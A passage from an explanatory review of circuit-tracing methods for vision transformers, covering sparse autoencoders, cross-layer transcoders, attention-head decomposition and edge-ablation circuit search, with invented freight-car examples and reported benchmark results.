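ViSAE starts with a "probing suite" of 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. Li and colleagues sort the concepts into four levels, loosely modelled on areas of the brain that process vision:

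- primitive: colours, edges and curves
- intermediate: textures and shapes
- object: whole objects and their parts
- scene: motions and relations, such as "jumping" or "above"

*Inside the Visual Mind* trains an SAE on the ViT's activations for its image suite, then matches each SAE feature to a concept in the vocabulary using CLIP's embedding space. For a new image, ViSAE encodes the activations at a layer and looks up the names of the active features. The paper reports that the suite covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet does, and that the vocabulary improves the accuracy of the names by 28.7% over existing concept sets. These figures concern the labels, so they don't show whether a feature's edges are correct.

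ViSAE measures the edges by ablating features one at a time. It sets a feature's activation at one layer to zero, decodes the edited list of features back into an activation vector, and runs the next transformer block on the result. A second SAE encodes the block's output, and the fall in each of its features is the strength of the edge from the ablated feature to that one. In Li and colleagues' school-bus example, one layer has features named "sign", "vehicle", "lights" and "trees", and the next has "stop sign", "bus" and "flashing lights". The strength of the edge from "sign" to "stop sign" is how much "stop sign" falls when "sign" is set to zero.

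Setting one SAE feature to zero disrupts the model far less than setting a whole layer to zero, because most features are already zero in most images. In the freight-car example, zeroing the wheel feature lowers d by 1.0, while replacing it with its median lowers d by 0.95. Once the edited features are decoded, a fair comparison is with the unedited reconstruction, because a comparison with the original activations would add the SAE's error to every edge.

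Unlike the corrected gradient, running the block again lets the attention heads recompute their weights, so the measurement includes a wheel feature that works by redirecting attention. It also requires no straight-line assumption. However, it needs a separate run of the block for every feature, while a gradient covers all the upstream features at once. ViSAE's edge strengths measure changes in the next layer's features rather than in the class score, so a strong edge into "flashing lights" helps to explain the label "school bus" only if "flashing lights" itself affects that label. And since ViSAE removes one feature at a time, it would still miss that graffiti can activate the freight-car feature without the others.

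### What lies between two layers

Both methods link one layer's features directly to the next layer's, leaving out the attention and MLP blocks between them. An edge from "wheel" to "freight car" shows that the first feature raises the second, but not whether an attention head carried the information to another token or an MLP block combined it with the container. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* lists this as a limitation, since its circuits reflect the two blocks only indirectly, through the gradients.

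Averaging over tokens also removes the spatial layout of parts, which InceptionV1's car circuit specifies. A residual replacement circuit would have the same "wheel" node whether the wheels were under the container or on top of it, unless a separate position feature distinguished the two. The averaging also hides how the CLS token gathers information from the patches, a question the researchers leave to future work.

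Finally, each trace describes one image. One can average the circuits for many images of freight cars, but the model may use different circuits to label two photographs of the same class, and the average may describe neither. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) object to SAE circuits mainly because they depend on the input in this way. They replace the SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, whose fixed weights link features in different layers regardless of the image.

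## What do transcoders add to the tracing?

An SAE describes the vectors that pass between a network's blocks, so any link between two SAE features runs through an MLP block with thousands of nonlinear units. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts the MLP block's output from its input, and researchers trace features through the transcoder instead of the block.

Transcoders became a tool for circuit analysis in language models. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it, a transcoder takes the block's input x and computes

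z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most features at zero. An SAE has almost the same equations but learns to reproduce x instead of MLP(x). Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, that determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, that it adds to the residual stream when it fires.

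The new target doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### Why the link splits in two

The influence of one SAE feature on another is a gradient through the MLP block. It depends on which hidden units are active, so it changes from image to image. Between two transcoder features, there is no such nonlinearity. The earlier feature s adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. On a single token, s therefore contributes

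a_s × (dec_s · enc_t)

to the sum that t compares with its threshold. The activation a_s depends on the image. The dot product does not, because both vectors stay the same once training is over. (Layer normalisation still rescales the stream by a factor that varies between images, and researchers treat that factor as a constant.)

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the wheel feature's decoder vector is (1, 0, 2) and the freight-car feature's encoder vector is (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.5, which is the wheel's weight in the invented freight-car example. A wheel activation of 2 in one photograph adds 1.0 to the freight-car sum, and an activation of 0.4 in another adds 0.2.

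Fixed weights show effects that a trace of one image cannot. In the invented example, the edge scores didn't show that graffiti alone could activate the freight-car feature. Its weight of 0.4 does, because a graffiti activation of 3.5 contributes 1.4, which exceeds the threshold of 1. The weight of −1 from "lake" also shows that it suppresses the freight-car feature, even though its edge score was zero in the photograph where it switched that feature off.

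These weights belong to the transcoder, however, and they describe the ViT only as well as the transcoder imitates it.

### One dictionary across the layers

If a network strengthens the same feature over several layers, separate transcoders learn a copy of it at each one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study of Anthropic's language models, dealt with this by introducing the cross-layer transcoder (CLT):

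z^l = φ(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{l′≤l} W_dec^{l′→l} z^{l′}

Here x^l is the input to the MLP block in layer l, ŷ^l is the reconstruction of its output, and φ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each, so a twelve-layer ViT needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes the circuits shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy about capital cities, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. Across the whole graph, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A CLT could likewise replace the chain of similar "wheel" nodes that an SAE circuit needs in a ViT with one node.

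To find the fixed weight between two CLT features, researchers add up the decoder vectors that s writes from its own layer up to the layer before t, and take the dot product of the total with t's encoder vector:

w_{s→t} = (Σ_{l_s ≤ l < l_t} dec_s^l) · enc_t

### Replacing the MLP blocks in CLIP

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches, which divide an image into only 49 squares. They then replaced the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions and measured how well CLIP still classified images. They had trained the CLTs only on activations from the intact model, but in the test each layer received the output of the replaced layers before it, so errors could build up.

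The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for CLTs that keep the 128 strongest features per token and layer. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Model (intact accuracy) | Tokens replaced | Layers 10–11 | Layers 7–11 | Layers 3–11 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (80.42) | CLS | 80.72 | 80.72 | 80.78 | 80.86 |
| ViT-B/32 (80.42) | Patches | 80.46 | 80.18 | 75.26 | 68.74 |
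| ViT-B/32 (80.42) | All | 80.58 | 80.44 | 75.36 | 68.90 |
| ViT-B/16 (84.34) | CLS | 84.38 | 84.16 | 84.08 | 84.02 |
| ViT-B/16 (84.34) | Patches | 84.22 | 84.24 | 82.76 | 81.40 |
| ViT-B/16 (84.34) | All | 84.36 | 84.32 | 82.64 | 80.94 |

Replacing every MLP block with the CLT for the CLS token alone does not reduce accuracy in ViT-B/32. This is a mild test, though, because it changes only one of the 50 tokens. The other 49 still go through the original MLP blocks, and the CLS token receives information from them through attention. When the CLT handles all the tokens, accuracy falls by 11.5 points, nearly all of it from layers 0 to 6.

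On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the CLT reconstructs layer 0 almost perfectly and does worst in layers 7 to 9. But an early error does more damage because it passes through more layers, and attention spreads it to other tokens. The replacement is still least reliable when it includes the early patch tokens, where a network would assemble edges and textures into parts. A CLT circuit for "freight car" is therefore more reliable in its last few steps than in the steps from rounded edges to wheels. The problem is smaller in ViT-B/16, which loses 3.4 points, or only 1.2 with a CLT that learns a threshold for each feature. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that smaller patches are easier to approximate because each holds less information.

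Predictions can also change when accuracy barely does. On CIFAR-100, replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs in ViT-B/32 changed accuracy by at most a tenth of a point but changed 10.4% of the predicted labels. Replacing the outputs for all the patch tokens instead changed 35.2% of the labels.

Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs in the same test, scoring 70.10% on ImageNet-100 when they replaced every MLP. But in language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the original model's output more often than per-layer transcoders did. The case for using CLTs on a ViT therefore depends on what we can learn from their cross-layer links.

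### Where the CLS token gets its credit

Since a CLT builds each MLP output as a sum over earlier layers, one can ask how much each layer supplies. Chatzoudis and colleagues write c_{i→j} for what the features of layer i contribute to the reconstruction ŷ_j, and score it by

C_{i→j} = (c_{i→j} · ŷ_j) / ‖ŷ_j‖²

The scores for one target layer add up to 1. A negative score means that a layer's contribution points against the total.

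For patch tokens, most of the credit goes to the layer itself, and a little goes to neighbouring layers and layer 0. For the CLS token, the credit is spread over many layers, and several early layers score as high as the last layer or higher. The scores are for the output of the last MLP block, which is one term in the final CLS vector.

For any one image, a few layers still dominate. On ImageNet-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP output for the CLS token, and accuracy fell from 80.54% to 74.86%. When they kept only the top four layers, accuracy was 80.48%. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by only half a point.

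The CLS token may gather evidence throughout the network, as its role would suggest, or CLTs may overstate the contribution of early layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the second can happen, using a hand-built network with two layers. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A CLT reproduced all the outputs perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. In the network itself, removing the second-layer neuron that performs the check destroys the answer.

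The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalises each additional active feature but adds almost no penalty when an already active feature writes to further layers. The researchers found signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2, the CLT had over three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all of the credit in CLT circuits went to layers 0 and 1.

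This bias probably isn't the whole explanation in CLIP, because the same CLT that spreads the CLS token's credit keeps the patch tokens' credit local. But it is a serious problem for anyone looking for parts. If a ViT builds "freight car" from "wheel", and "wheel" from dark curves, a CLT may link the dark curves straight to "freight car", making the network appear to skip the wheel.

### Keeping the intermediate steps

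Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because each must reproduce its block's output from that block's input. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them on CLIP and DINOv2 to study how a ViT connects an icon with an abstract word. For example, one icon for "angry" shows a face and fire.

For each icon, they traced the word's score back through all positive links, dividing each feature's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes receive the largest share of credit at every layer, and the share for object features grows with depth. Credit peaks in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and drops sharply after layer 6. So early layers can receive a lot of credit even without a CLT, although this measure is somewhat biased towards them because every path leads back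 towards the input.

Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At one of the higher noise levels, adding noise to the features that carried half of the credit cut the probability of the correct word to roughly a seventh. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The traced features clearly matter, but the study used icons, which have little background, so it can't show whether a circuit for a photograph would rely on features of the object or its surroundings.

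### A circuit read from the weights

Ding and colleagues traced each icon separately. Chen and colleagues also wanted a circuit that holds for a model in general, so they trained CLTs on CLIP, the original DINO and a supervised ViT. Larger dictionaries with more active features rebuilt the MLP outputs more accurately, but each feature was less likely to have a single meaning. Chen and colleagues settled on 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at a time.

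The "global concept circuit" starts from the fixed weights w_{s→t}. These weights can be large even between unrelated features, because the twelve layers contain 73,728 features in a space of only 768 dimensions and the features' directions have to overlap. Researchers call such weights interference weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a model that builds words from fragments. The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other large weights in the same model were useful, so a reader can't tell which weights to trust from their size alone.

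Chen and colleagues correct for interference by multiplying each weight by how often its two features fire together:

ŵ_{s→t} = P(a_s > 0 and a_t > 0) × w_{s→t}

The next table applies this to three links into an invented "freight car" feature.

| Earlier feature | Fixed weight | Both active | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| Piano keys | 0.9 | 0.001% | 0.000009 |
| Lake | −1 | 0% | 0 |

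Reweighting removes the accidental link from "piano keys", as it should. It also removes the link from "lake", even though that link has a real effect, because the two features never fire together. They never do so because one suppresses the other. Ameisen and colleagues describe this failure for a similar correction of their own. They also found that their correction can rank links with tiny weights at the top when the two features often occur together. Reweighting also makes the circuit depend on the images, because the frequencies come from a dataset.

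The full graph is too large to read, so Chen and colleagues extract a smaller one for each class. They run images of the class through the model and take the last-layer features that fire most strongly. For each of these, they add the few earlier features with the strongest reweighted links to it, then do the same for each new feature until there are none left to add.

### Removing ten concepts

To check whether these circuits reflect what the model uses, Chen and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes and set each class's ten most important upstream features to their mean activations. For comparison, they did the same to ten random features and to ten chosen by only one half of the formula. The table gives mean accuracy.

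| Model | Intact | Random | Fixed weight only | Co-activation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

In all three models, the combined score finds the features whose removal does the most damage. The gap is wide for CLIP and the supervised ViT. DINO's result is less certain because its combined score beats the fixed weights by only 0.05. Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so a change of that size can arise without any meaningful choice of features.

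Like faithfulness, the test also concerns the features, not the links between them.

### Circuits for single images

Chen and colleagues use the same CLT to build an "instance concept circuit" for a single photograph. They estimate the strength of each link by attribution patching, the method also used for SAE circuits, and sum the links between each pair of features over all tokens. They then remove the features that contribute little to the class score, followed by the weak links between the remaining features.

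They compared the CLT circuits with SAE circuits of the same dictionary size and sparsity, again on 50 classes. The CLT circuits had better faithfulness and completeness in all three models and at every circuit size. In CLIP, they scored higher by an average of 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness.

Chen and colleagues' SAE baseline may fall well short of what SAEs can do, so it is too early to conclude that transcoders are simply better. Correcting the gradients raised the faithfulness of the residual replacement model's SAE circuits on CLIP by 30 points, and Chen and colleagues describe no such correction for their SAE or transcoder circuits.

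### CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT compared

Chen and colleagues also added up the global weights between each pair of layers to see whether the three training regimes connect layers differently. The strongest connections are between deep layers in CLIP, between shallow and middle layers in DINO, and mostly between neighbouring layers in the supervised ViT.

They use these patterns to explain what each model is good at. They argue that CLIP generalises well because it relies on high-level concepts, and that DINO suits tasks that label every pixel because it concentrates on colours and textures. The supervised ViT develops class features gradually and can recognise easy classes early. For example, a "cat" feature appears in layer 8.

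The patterns are compatible with these explanations, but Chen and colleagues didn't test them. They could, for example, have weakened the links between DINO's shallow and middle layers and checked whether its pixel labelling suffered more than its classification. They also compare circuits across the models for only one class, "cat". CLIP learned from different images than the other two models, so its circuits may reflect the data as much as the use of captions.

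Mohan and colleagues' stripe test and the border features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 give some independent support to the account of DINO. The account of CLIP is harder to reconcile with Chatzoudis and colleagues' finding that early layers account for much of the CLS token's credit. One study measures links between features and the other measures contributions to an MLP output, so which layers seem to matter in CLIP depends partly on the measure.

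### The missing attention

A transcoder approximates an MLP block, which processes each token separately, so the fixed weight w_{s→t} describes a link between two features on the same token. But a wheel feature fires on patch tokens, while CLIP's output is computed from the CLS token, and only attention can carry information from the patch tokens to the CLS token. The global circuit's weights leave out this path through attention. The circuit reflects it at most through how often the two features fire together.

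Dunefsky and colleagues show how to include a head. Its contribution to a later feature t is

attention weight × (W_OVᵀ enc_t · x_source)

where x_source is the token that the head reads from and W_OV is the head's fixed matrix for what it copies. The second factor measures how much of the copied information matches feature t. The first is the weight the head gives to that token, and it changes with every image.

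Most tracing methods treat the attention weights as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues do this, as do Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. That paper traces the language half of Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about pictures. Like SAE circuits with corrected gradients, both groups' circuits therefore don't show why a head attended where it did.

Ameisen and colleagues found cases where this made their graphs almost useless. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits that an attention head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

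## Which attention heads and MLP blocks carry the class?

Transcoder circuits replace the MLP blocks with approximations and take the attention weights as given. Researchers can avoid both compromises by building the circuit from the network's own attention heads and MLP blocks. Such a circuit includes the heads that move information between patches, but it is harder to read because its parts have names like "head 7 in layer 9" rather than labels a person understands, such as "wheel".

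### Direct contributions to the class

Since the final CLS vector is a sum, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could divide CLIP's class score among the heads and MLP blocks that contributed to it. They also divided each head's output among the tokens it reads from:

c_{i,l,h} = P α_i^{l,h} W_VO^{l,h} z_i^{l−1}

Here z_i^{l−1} is token i as it enters layer l, α is the weight that head h gives to that token when it updates the CLS token, W_VO is the head's fixed copying matrix, and P is CLIP's final projection. The result lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so its dot product with the vector for "a photo of a freight car" measures how much one patch adds to the freight-car score through one head.

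To see which contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three CLIP models. Replacing the attention blocks' direct contributions also had little effect until the last four layers, where accuracy fell sharply.

They then looked for the role of each head in those four layers. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with about 3,500 short image descriptions. It picks the one along which the head's output varies most between images, removes that description's direction from the output, and repeats. In a 24-layer CLIP model, one head's top descriptions were all shapes, such as "an isosceles triangle", and other heads specialised in colours, textures or counting. Another head's descriptions were places, such as a park and a subway station,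 so a separate head can carry evidence about the surroundings to the output. Some heads had no clear role.

Adding up the contributions for each patch gives a map of the evidence for a class. Gandelsman and colleagues used such maps to outline objects and classified 75% of pixels correctly, more than any earlier method they compared. This suggests that the strongest direct evidence in CLIP tends to come from patches on the object. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other ViTs, including some that restrict attention to windows of the image, for which the simple sum does not apply directly.

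The MLP blocks may still matter a great deal, because they change the patch tokens that later heads read. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, examined those tokens by multiplying them by the classifier's own matrix E, which has one row per class:

p_i = E x_i

Applying E to a patch token x_i at any layer treats the token as if it were the final CLS token and gives its score for every class. In the last layer of a supervised ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens, although the model applies E only to the CLS token. The MLP blocks made their strongest class-specific changes shortly before the last layer, and the last attention block then copied the result into the CLS token. Attention blocks made weaker changes, but earlier and to more tokens.

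Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked inside the MLP blocks for the hidden units that matter most, choosing one per layer to form a "neuron path". They scale the activations w̄ of the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values, and add up the gradients of the class probability F along the way:

JAS = Σ_n w̄_n ∫₀¹ Σ_l ∂F(αw̄_1, …, αw̄_N)/∂w_l dα

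The search starts at the first layer and adds whichever neuron gives the highest joint attribution score (JAS) when combined with those already chosen. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the chosen neurons, not just its own, so the score is not a change in probability. For ViT-L/32 the score is 1.0086, which exceeds the largest possible change in probability, 1.

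Removing the path neurons is a better test. Setting the 12 path neurons of ViT-B/16 to zero, out of 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks, lowered accuracy by 2.4%, while removing the most active neuron in each layer instead made almost no difference. In a masked autoencoder, removing the path neurons lowered accuracy by 26.5%. Classes with similar meanings also tended to share path neurons. But the method picks one neuron in every layer, even if none there is important, and it leaves out attention. A path is therefore a list of influential neurons, and there is no evidence that each one passes information to the next.

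### Cutting connections one at a time

Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, searches for the connections between components. It adapts Automatic Circuit Discovery, an algorithm for language models. The nodes of its graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output logits. Every block takes in the sum of earlier components' outputs to the residual stream, so each component has an edge to every later one.

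ViT-B would have 11,611 edges if each attention head had its own input node. Vi-CD reduces this to 2,041 by giving all the heads in an attention block one shared input node, though each head keeps a separate output. An edge into an attention block therefore reaches all twelve heads or none, so the circuit can't show which heads used the information.

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues take 128 images that the model classifies correctly, and pair each with a copy in which generated background replaces the object. The input to component v is then

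in_v = Σ_u [ i_uv r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(x̃) ]

where u runs over the earlier components, r_u is what u adds to the residual stream, x is the original image and x̃ is the corrupted copy. The indicator i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. (For edges in the circuit, r_u(x) has to be what u computes from its own patched input. If it were a fixed value from an untouched run, only the edges into the logits would affect the result.)

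The search goes as follows:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Switch one edge to its value from the corrupted copy.
3. If the target class's logit barely changes, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges.
5. Run the model with only the remaining edges intact, and measure how often it still predicts the right class.

Each test runs the actual model, so the heads recompute their attention weights. The search can therefore detect edges that matter because they redirect attention, which the corrected gradients miss. But Vi-CD has to test each edge at least once, which makes it slow on large models. The order of the tests can also matter, because if two edges carry the same information, removing the first makes the second necessary.

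### Small circuits, shared by related classes

On the supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200, kept nearly all the model's accuracy. They were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the strongest gradient-based method that Żukowska and colleagues tried. EAP-IG scores each edge with integrated gradients. Sampling ten points instead of three hardly helped. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did little better than removing edges at random.

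Some of this gap may come from the distortions that LibraGrad corrects, since Żukowska and colleagues describe no such correction for the gradient methods. It is also unclear how many classes the result covers, because their main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class but their appendix describes circuits for Imagenette, a subset of ten easily distinguished classes.

The overlap between two classes' circuits is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 edges with 100 in common would have an overlap of 100/300, or 0.33. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlaps far more with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi than with the one for "revolver". The revolver circuit overlaps most with those for "rifle" and "assault rifle", and little with those for animals.

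The two corgis probably don't owe their overlap to the lawns they are photographed on, because the corrupted copies keep the lawns. Similar ears, fur and body shapes are a likelier reason. Still, one edge carries everything that a head or MLP block writes, which may include dozens of features. Two classes can share an edge and use different information from it. (The union of two class circuits can also tell the two classes apart, which bears on whether circuits combine like building blocks.)

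### What the inpainted copy hides

An invented example shows how much the results depend on the choice of corrupted image. Suppose three heads add directly to the freight-car logit. The table gives their contributions for the original photograph and two edited versions.

| Head responds to | Original | Car painted out | Rails replaced by grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Graffiti on the car | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
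| Rails | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Vi-CD uses the version with the car painted out. Switching the rail head's edge to the corrupted copy replaces 2 with 2, so the logit stays the same and the edge is removed from the circuit. Together, the remaining wheel and graffiti edges appear to reproduce the full 6.5, but 2 of those units still come through the removed rail head's edge.

In the real results, too, fewer than 10% of the edges are enough to recognise the object when the rest still supply the background. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects rather than for background correlations. So a circuit without rails is not evidence that the model ignores them. Circuits based on average activations, such as those of Chen and colleagues, can still include the rails.

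Graffiti stays in the Vi-CD circuit because the inpainting removes it from the image along with the car. The method therefore separates the object from its surroundings, but does not separate the object's parts from spurious cues on it.

Even that separation is imperfect. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so removing one thing makes the head attend more to the rest. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports an example from a ViT-B/16 run on 200 chest X-rays. In 62% of the images, one head attended mainly to the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text. Painting over the corner raised the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in those images and hardly changed it in the others. A rail head could likewise attend more to the rails once the car is gone. Its edge would then show a difference and might stay in the circuit,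 although the rails are the same in both images.

### Keeping the object and changing the background

The reverse corruption keeps the freight car and replaces the rails. In the example, the search now removes the wheel and graffiti edges and keeps the rail edge. On a real ViT, the same search would find the connections through which the surroundings raise the class score. Comparing the two circuits would also show where the network combines evidence from the object and the background. If the circuits share most of their edges from the middle layers on, the network combines the evidence early. If they share few edges before the logits, one could remove the background's influence without greatly impairing recognition of the object.

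The new background would need to be chosen carefully, because grass only removes the rails, while a harbour also adds evidence for "container ship". The images would not be hard to make, since ForAug, the dataset that supplies Vi-CD's inpainted copies, was designed for recombining objects and backgrounds. No published circuit search on a ViT appears to have used such images.

The closest work studies individual heads. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. It takes only the mismatched images, such as a waterbird on land, measures each head's direct contribution to one bird class over the other, and compares the images CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that stand out in the errors probably carry the influence of the background, and heads that stand out in the correct predictions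 probably carry that of the bird.

When Yeo and colleagues repeated the search with the background as the class, a different head ranked first. Ablating it damaged background recognition much more than ablating the head from the first search. They concluded that the head from the first search links the background to a type of bird, while the other represents the background itself. In a similar test on gender and occupation, however, the same heads performed both functions.

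This is close to what the reverse corruption would show, but it covers only the heads' direct contributions to the output. It also compares different photographs, so the birds differ as well as the outcomes, a problem that Vi-CD's image pairs would avoid by keeping the bird the same.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi held the rest of the image fixed, but they examined the attention of only one head and did not search for a circuit. They also ablated that head in a ViT fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head attended to the corner and in 5.2% of the others, so the ablation had no effect specific to the text. When they also ablated two more suspect heads, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% and 11.7% of the same two groups, respectively. They argue that other heads carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the head extracted information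 from the text that nothing later in the network used.

### How information moves between patches

A wheel usually covers several patches and a freight car many more, so the network has to combine their contents somewhere. Vilas and colleagues tested whether this happens among the patch tokens or only in the CLS token by setting the attention weights between different patches to zero in ViT-B/32. The share of patch tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Cutting the patches off from the CLS token made no difference. Patch tokens therefore build up class information from one another, although removing all attention between patches may also have disrupted the network in other ways.

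Object and background tokens exchange information. Vilas and colleagues removed either the tokens on the object or those around it, then measured the share of remaining tokens for which the correct class still ranked first.

| Tokens measured | All tokens present | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| Around the object | 56.2% | 38.7% |

The surrounding tokens lose about a third of their score without the object, so part of their class information came from it. The rest needs no object at all, and suggests that the network's idea of a class includes its usual surroundings. (The gap left by the missing tokens still has the object's outline, which may have helped.)

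In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), researchers scored the patches of a supervised ViT-B/16 by how closely their features matched the CLS token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. Yet masking the top-scoring patches in the image did not reduce accuracy, even when more than half of all patches were masked, and could raise it slightly. The researchers infer that information about the object had spread into the background tokens. This is another reason not to assume that a background token carries only information about the background.

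Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, traced how information moves through the layers of a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. They copied single tokens between an image with two objects, A and B, and one with only A. In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's token did the same, even though A was already there, so A's token evidently contained information about B by then. Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the last layers.

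Huang and Chang also trained linear classifiers to predict the count from each token. By the middle layers, the classifiers could predict it from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, well before copying that token had any effect. In the last layers they could also predict it from the object tokens, but copying those no longer had an effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, which would overwrite whatever they copied in. The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but counting black shapes is much simpler than assembling a wheel from curves.

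A post on the forum LessWrong proposed a more specific mechanism for that assembly, modelled on a two-step circuit in language models. A head in an early layer would attend to the patches next to a given patch, and a later "composition head" would combine the first head's output in that patch's token. For a grasshopper, the token might then hold the green colour, the long diagonal and the curved outline of the insect's head, and an MLP block could recognise the combination.

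The post's evidence was attention maps from a ViT-B/32, in which attention is mostly local in early layers and spreads across the image from about layer 8. Its author had not looked for composition heads, and no published experiment appears to have tested the idea since. The results on class information and counting fit the idea, but they would also fit almost any account in which patches exchange information before the CLS token collects it. Vi-CD can't test it either, because each of its edges carries a component's output for all the tokens at once. A direct test would ablate the heads that attend to neighbouring patches and check whether features for parts, such as the forehead feature, stop firing while features for colours within a single patch keep firing.

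## Are class features built from parts?

Even if attention heads assemble neighbouring patches into a wheel, a ViT doesn't have to recognise a freight car by its wheels. If it does use them, "built from parts" can still mean three different things:

- **Additive evidence:** each part feature raises the class feature by some amount.
- **Joint need:** the parts together raise the class feature by more than the sum of their separate effects.
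- **Arrangement:** the same parts raise the class feature more in their usual positions than in other positions.

A network that only adds up evidence would give a scrapyard with loose wheels and a container as high a score as a train.

### Testing whether parts need each other

Joint need has a simple test. For two part features A and B, compute

interaction = f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

Here f(A,B) is the class feature's activation with both parts active, f(A) and f(B) are its activations with only that part active, and f(∅) is its activation with both ablated. If the result is zero, the two effects add up. A positive result means the parts reinforce each other, and a negative one means either can partly substitute for the other.

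The next table applies the test to the invented freight-car feature, which switches on only when the weighted sum of wheel, container and graffiti exceeds 1.

| Active parts | Activation without graffiti | Activation with graffiti |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and container | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Wheel only | 0 | 1.4 |
| Container only | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | 0.95 | 0 |

Without graffiti, the interaction is 1.2 − 0 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.95, so most of the activation depends on both parts being present. With graffiti, the interaction is zero, because the graffiti alone pushes the sum over the threshold, and above the threshold each part simply adds its own contribution. The same two parts can therefore interact in one photograph but not in another.

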